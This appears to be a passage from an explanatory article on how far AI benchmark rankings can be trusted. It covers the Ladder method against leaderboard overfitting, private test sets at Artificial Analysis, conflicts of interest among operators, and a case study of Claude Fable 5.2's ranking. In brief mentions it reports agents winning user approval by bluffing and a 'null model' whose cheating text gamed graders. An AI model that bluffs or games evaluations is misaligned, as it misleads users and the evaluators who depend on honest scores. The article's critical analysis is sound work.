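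Epoch's test is small, and its tasks come from one research organisation with demanding standards. But it does show that a model can do some tasks well enough to be useful. Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index makes a similar comparison with paid freelancers. It covers projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from mid-2026, which newer models have since surpassed. Here too, the top model failed on most projects. Claude Fable 5 met the standard on 15.8% of them, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best agent at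 the index's launch met it on 2.5%.

These tests grade finished work, but they don't show whether people who use a higher-ranked model get more done. Finding that out would take a trial that randomly assigned similar workers to models several places apart in the ranking and measured their results. Arena's agent ranking comes closest, but it relies partly on users' approval, which an agent can win by bluffing.

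### Decisions that a rank can inform

A rank is most useful for drawing up a shortlist. A model near the bottom of AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and Arena is very unlikely to be the best choice for general use, so there is no need to test it. A rank also helps track progress over a year or more, when the gaps between models are large, provided the test hasn't changed.

Developers can use a benchmark to check whether a change to their model helped, but only if they aren't training on the test or closely related data. Cohere's researchers did train on such data in their experiment with Arena data.

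A rank is a poor guide to choosing between the leading models, whose order may be due to chance. Price, speed and style can easily matter more. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index. But according to thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic itself recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks, and thezvi expects little difference between the two in everyday use. Fable is for unusually long or difficult work.

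For a specialised job, a trial on the user's own tasks is a better guide than any published score. A trial of 20 or 30 tasks is enough to reveal a large difference, such as one model misunderstanding half the requests. It is too small to separate two nearly equal models, but the choice between them matters less.

A rank helps least in deciding whether to let a model work without supervision. That decision depends on how often the model fails, how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would notice it. A short trial can also mislead, because a model that completes 50 tasks without an error could still have a true failure rate as high as 6%. That rate may be fine for a model that drafts emails for a person to read, but it would probably be far too high for one that pays invoices on its own, even if no other model did better.

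## What makes a benchmark claim believable?

Developers can learn about a test from its questions or from the scores they get back. The people who run a benchmark can limit both, though doing so has drawbacks. Readers can check some things themselves.

### Publishing only clear improvements

Machine-learning competitions had this problem before language-model leaderboards did. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such competitions, a team might have to predict which of several thousand photos people will rate as good. The team submits its predictions, and Kaggle scores them against answers it keeps secret. Kaggle posts the score on a public leaderboard, and the team can use it to decide what to try next.

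With enough submissions, a team can raise its score without predicting anything. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how this works for questions with two possible answers:

1. The team submits many lists of random guesses.
2. It keeps the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. For each question, it takes the answer that most of the kept lists gave, and submits the result.

Each kept list happens to match the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random lists, the average kept list is right about 50.6% of the time, and the combined list should score about 61%. The combined list would still be right only half the time on any other questions. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 answers, the error in the public score grew rapidly with the number of submissions.

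Kaggle limits how often teams may submit and ranks them at the end on answers that the public leaderboard never used. These safeguards protect the final ranking, but not the public one during the contest.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give each team less feedback. Under their rule, called the Ladder, the leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the team's best published score by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It rounds each new score it publishes to the nearest multiple of the margin. The table shows five submissions with a margin of 2 points.

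| Submission | True score on the test | Score needed | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | any | 70 |
| 2 | 71.4 | above 72 | 70 |
| 3 | 72.9 | above 72 | 72 |
| 4 | 69.0 | above 74 | 72 |
| 5 | 73.8 | above 74 | 72 |

The team can't tell that its second attempt was slightly better than its first, or that its fourth was much worse. This defeats the random-guess attack, because each new best score makes the next one harder to reach by luck. Only a handful of the 1,000 lists would produce a new published score, so the team would have few lists it could usefully combine. Blum and Hardt found that the Ladder's score was then wrong by no more than the luckiest random list would be, which is about 2.6 points with 4,000 questions and 1,000 lists.

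If the margin is too small, a lucky submission can count as an improvement, and if it is too large, real progress can go unrecognized. Blum and Hardt therefore also give a version that calculates the margin from the results. It compares the new submission with the previous best question by question and requires a lead of more than one standard error.

They tried this version on 1,785 submissions that 200 teams had made to a real Kaggle contest about photo quality. Only a few neighbouring entries in the top ten changed places. This is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not that this contest needed it, because there was little overfitting without it. The leader of the public ranking was significantly better than only two of the other nine entries in the top ten, so most of that order could have been due to chance.

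Halving the Ladder's worst-case error takes about eight times as many questions, instead of the usual four. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for the same accuracy also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so ten accounts require about ten times as many questions. Private variants of a language model work much like extra accounts. Blum and Hardt propose running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that a new entry has to beat the current holder of a place by the margin, whoever submitted it.

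The Ladder works only if nobody but the operator can calculate the score. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and IFEval publish their questions and grading methods, so a developer can score a thousand versions of a model in private and submit the best. Arena could use a rule like the Ladder, but its testing policy instead gives developers the score of every private variant.

### Private and refreshed questions

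Keeping the questions or answers secret prevents developers from practising on them, though it would not have stopped the null model, whose cheating text worked without access to the requests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis said it had doubled the weight of private test sets in its Intelligence Index to 40% to reduce "the ability for labs to game evaluations". On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5, the first with a majority of the index on private data.

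The table gives the weights and graders from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The first five tests make up 60% of the index and are private, meaning the company or the test's makers hold back the questions or the answers.

| Test | Subject | Weight | Tasks | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (private) | Office projects | 15% | 91 | Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
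| FrontierCode 2.0 (private) | Changes to open-source software | 15% | 132 | Programs and an OpenAI model |
| AA-Omniscience (private) | Facts, and guessing | 15% | 3,000 | An OpenAI model |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (private) | Physics | 10% | 40 | The test makers' server |
| AutomationBench-AA (private) | Office workflows | 5% | 657 | Programs |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 15% | 70 | Programs |
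| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 10% | 66 | Programs |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | 10% | 1,000 | An OpenAI model |
| GDP.pdf | Long documents | 5% | 100 | An OpenAI model |

The change affected models unequally. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the best open model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had promised to make the model available for download but had not yet done so. IT之家 concludes that the private questions removed points that models had gained by training for public tests.

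The scores on the separate tests don't fit that explanation well. IT之家 names HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science as the tests with the most glaring gaps, and both are public. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. On FrontierCode, which is private, Kimi scored 25.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. An earlier version, Kimi K3, had the second-highest score on AA-Briefcase in July, when all of that test's data was already private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

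Kimi's best result was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, where it ranked first with 67%. That could reflect training on similar tasks or real skill at command-line work.

New tasks and weights also changed the scores. Version 5 dropped four tests and gave 30% of the weight to two that were new to the index, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. Removing easy questions also widens the gaps between models. Artificial Analysis cut 30 of CritPt's 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. Suppose one model solves 50 of the 70 problems, another solves 45, and both solve the 30 easy ones. The gap between them is about 7 points on all 70 problems and 12.5 on the remaining 40.

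A better way to measure the effect of secrecy would be to compare each model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably been trained on them. AA-Omniscience suits this comparison because the company publishes a sample of the questions and keeps the rest private.

### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders can check a public benchmark's questions for mistakes, but with a private one they have to rely on the operator to find them. Benchmarks do contain mistakes. Artificial Analysis corrected two of its tests in September, and in November it regraded every model on CritPt after the test's developers made the grading more reliable.

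Private questions don't stay entirely private when the model being tested runs only on its developer's computers, because the operator has to send the questions there. A developer that kept them could train a later model on them, though it would still have to work out the answers. Secret answers are therefore safer than secret questions. CritPt, for example, keeps its solutions on its makers' server.

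Replacing questions limits the damage from leaks, but it means old scores can't be compared with new ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the index when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on its release on 1 September, 53 on version 4.3 about a week later, and 50 on the current version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. So the company launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to put language models released since November 2022 on a single scale.

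Good new questions are also hard to write. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that raising a score is expensive, but that developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than benchmark makers have of how to build meaningful tests of the best models.

### Who pays the operator?

When a test is private, readers have to trust its operator instead of the model's developer, and operators often earn money from the companies they rank. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions from 3,000 dollars a quarter, advertises them with an invitation to join "the world's leading AI labs", and offers support with benchmarking. Arena sells evaluations to developers whose models appear on its lists. Such an operator might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a large customer, or to adopt a rule that its customers dislike.

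LMArena argues that its leaderboard is believable because outsiders can check it. In its *Leaderboard Policy* from September 2025, the company points out that its ranking software is open source and that it publishes part of its data and logs changes to its method. It concludes that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data".

Huang and colleagues could identify the two votes that decided a first place only because Arena's operators had published the data. But outsiders can recalculate a ranking only from the votes that Arena releases, and Arena does not release the scores of unsuccessful private variants. Arena also lets every developer test several variants, which favors large companies because they can afford to build more variants than a university can.

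Artificial Analysis can't offer the same check on its private tests without revealing the questions. It does publish its weights, grading instructions and version history, and some of its tests come from outside organisations, including FrontierCode from Cognition and AutomationBench from the software company Zapier. No single organisation writes every question, but the test makers can have interests of their own. Cognition, for example, sells an AI coding agent.

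Independent tests cost money, and the companies most willing to pay for them are often the ones that build models. A ranking can be right despite this conflict of interest, but the conflict makes published methods and outside checks more important.

### Six questions for a reader

A reader who sees that a model ranks first on a benchmark can ask:

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, with what settings, and on which version of the benchmark?
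2. Who ran the test, and who pays them?
3. How many variants did the developer try before choosing this one?
4. Who or what graded the answers?
5. How wide is the margin of error, compared with the lead?
6. Does a test that the developer couldn't have practised on give a similar result?

The last question is often the most revealing. IFBench, for example, showed how narrow some models' IFEval skills were. In a more recent example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The previous record was 7.8%. ARC-AGI-3's makers credited better reasoning.

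But Opus 5 was developed after the format of the games had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with the model having been trained on games of that type, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

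### Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. We can ask the six questions about this claim.

The testers used Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting, which lets the model reason longest before it answers. The effort setting makes a large difference. On version 5 of the index, IT之家 reports, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its maximum setting than at its low one, while the cost per task rose from 0.98 to 10.04 dollars. Someone who uses Fable at a lower setting shouldn't expect performance that matches its score of 65.

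A benchmark score for Fable may partly reflect another model, because requests that its safeguards flag as risky may go to a less capable one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers of the earlier Fable 5 had to choose between measuring that model alone and measuring what a customer would get, including refusals and answers from the substitute, Claude Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis's tests, about 8% of Fable 5's tasks went to the substitute. For Fable 5.1, substitutes wrote about 4% of the output. The share for Fable 5.2 is unclear.

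Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, sold with fewer restrictions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives a leading score of 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, but that score is for Mythos. Fable might do worse, because 19 of the test's 70 tasks are in the life sciences, where Fable's safeguards are strict. The comparisons in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* give Fable's results with safeguards on unless otherwise noted.

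The score could have come from either version 5.0 of the index or version 5.0.1, which replaced it during November. The change affected only the grading of CritPt, which makes up 10% of the index, so it probably matters little here.

Artificial Analysis ran the tests, which is better than relying on Anthropic's own results. But it had worked with Anthropic to test Fable 5.1 before its release. It is unclear whether it did the same for Fable 5.2 or whether Anthropic is a paying customer.

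The number of variants Anthropic tested is also unknown. It could have run the public tests, which make up 40% of the index, on any number of internal versions. It could not do that with the private 60% unless Artificial Analysis ran those tests for it before the release. Artificial Analysis also lists a model once for each effort setting, so Fable 5.1's first place is the rank of the best of its five entries. Luck plays little part in which entry scores highest, because effort has such a large effect.

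The grading is a relatively strong part of the claim. Programs grade 30% of the index and CritPt's server another 10%. OpenAI models grade or help to grade the other 60%, and any preference they have for their own family would work against Anthropic. Claude models grade only within AA-Briefcase, where they give about a third of the verdicts and models from OpenAI and Google give the rest. So a judge's preference for its own family could have helped Fable on only about 5% of the index.

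Artificial Analysis doesn't give a margin of error for the whole index in its description of the method, but the number of tasks in each test allows a rough estimate. If w is a test's weight and e is the standard error of its score, then

margin = 1.96 × √((w₁ × e₁)² + (w₂ × e₂)² + …).

The standard error is largest when a model scores 50%, so assuming that score on every test gives an upper limit. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and a standard error of 6.0 points, which adds 0.9 points of error to the index at a weight of 15%. CritPt, with 40 problems, adds 0.8 points, FrontierCode adds 0.7 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 adds 0.6. The tests with hundreds or thousands of questions add very little. Combining these errors gives the index a margin of about 3 points either way. This leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose score is a rating and needs a different calculation.

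The margin of error for the gap between two models would be at most about 4.2 points, and probably less because both answer the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points when version 5 came out, so Fable's 7-point lead over it is probably real. Fable's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is less certain. Carbon had overtaken Opus on the index by 28 October, so it had at least 58 points and Fable led it by at most 7. A lead of 2 or 3 points could be due to which tasks the index happens to contain.

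The private tests partly answer the last question, because Anthropic could not have practised on their exact questions. Most results outside the index are also good for Fable. Hindustan Times reports that Fable beat GPT-6 Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, with Carbon at 61.2%. But Carbon led on AutomationBench, which covers the kind of office work many companies would want to automate, with 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. Arena's voters ranked Fable 5.2 eighth in late November, though it was only 25 points behind the leader and had received few votes so far. No model, including Fable 5.2, met the standard expected of an employee on Epoch AI's own office tasks.
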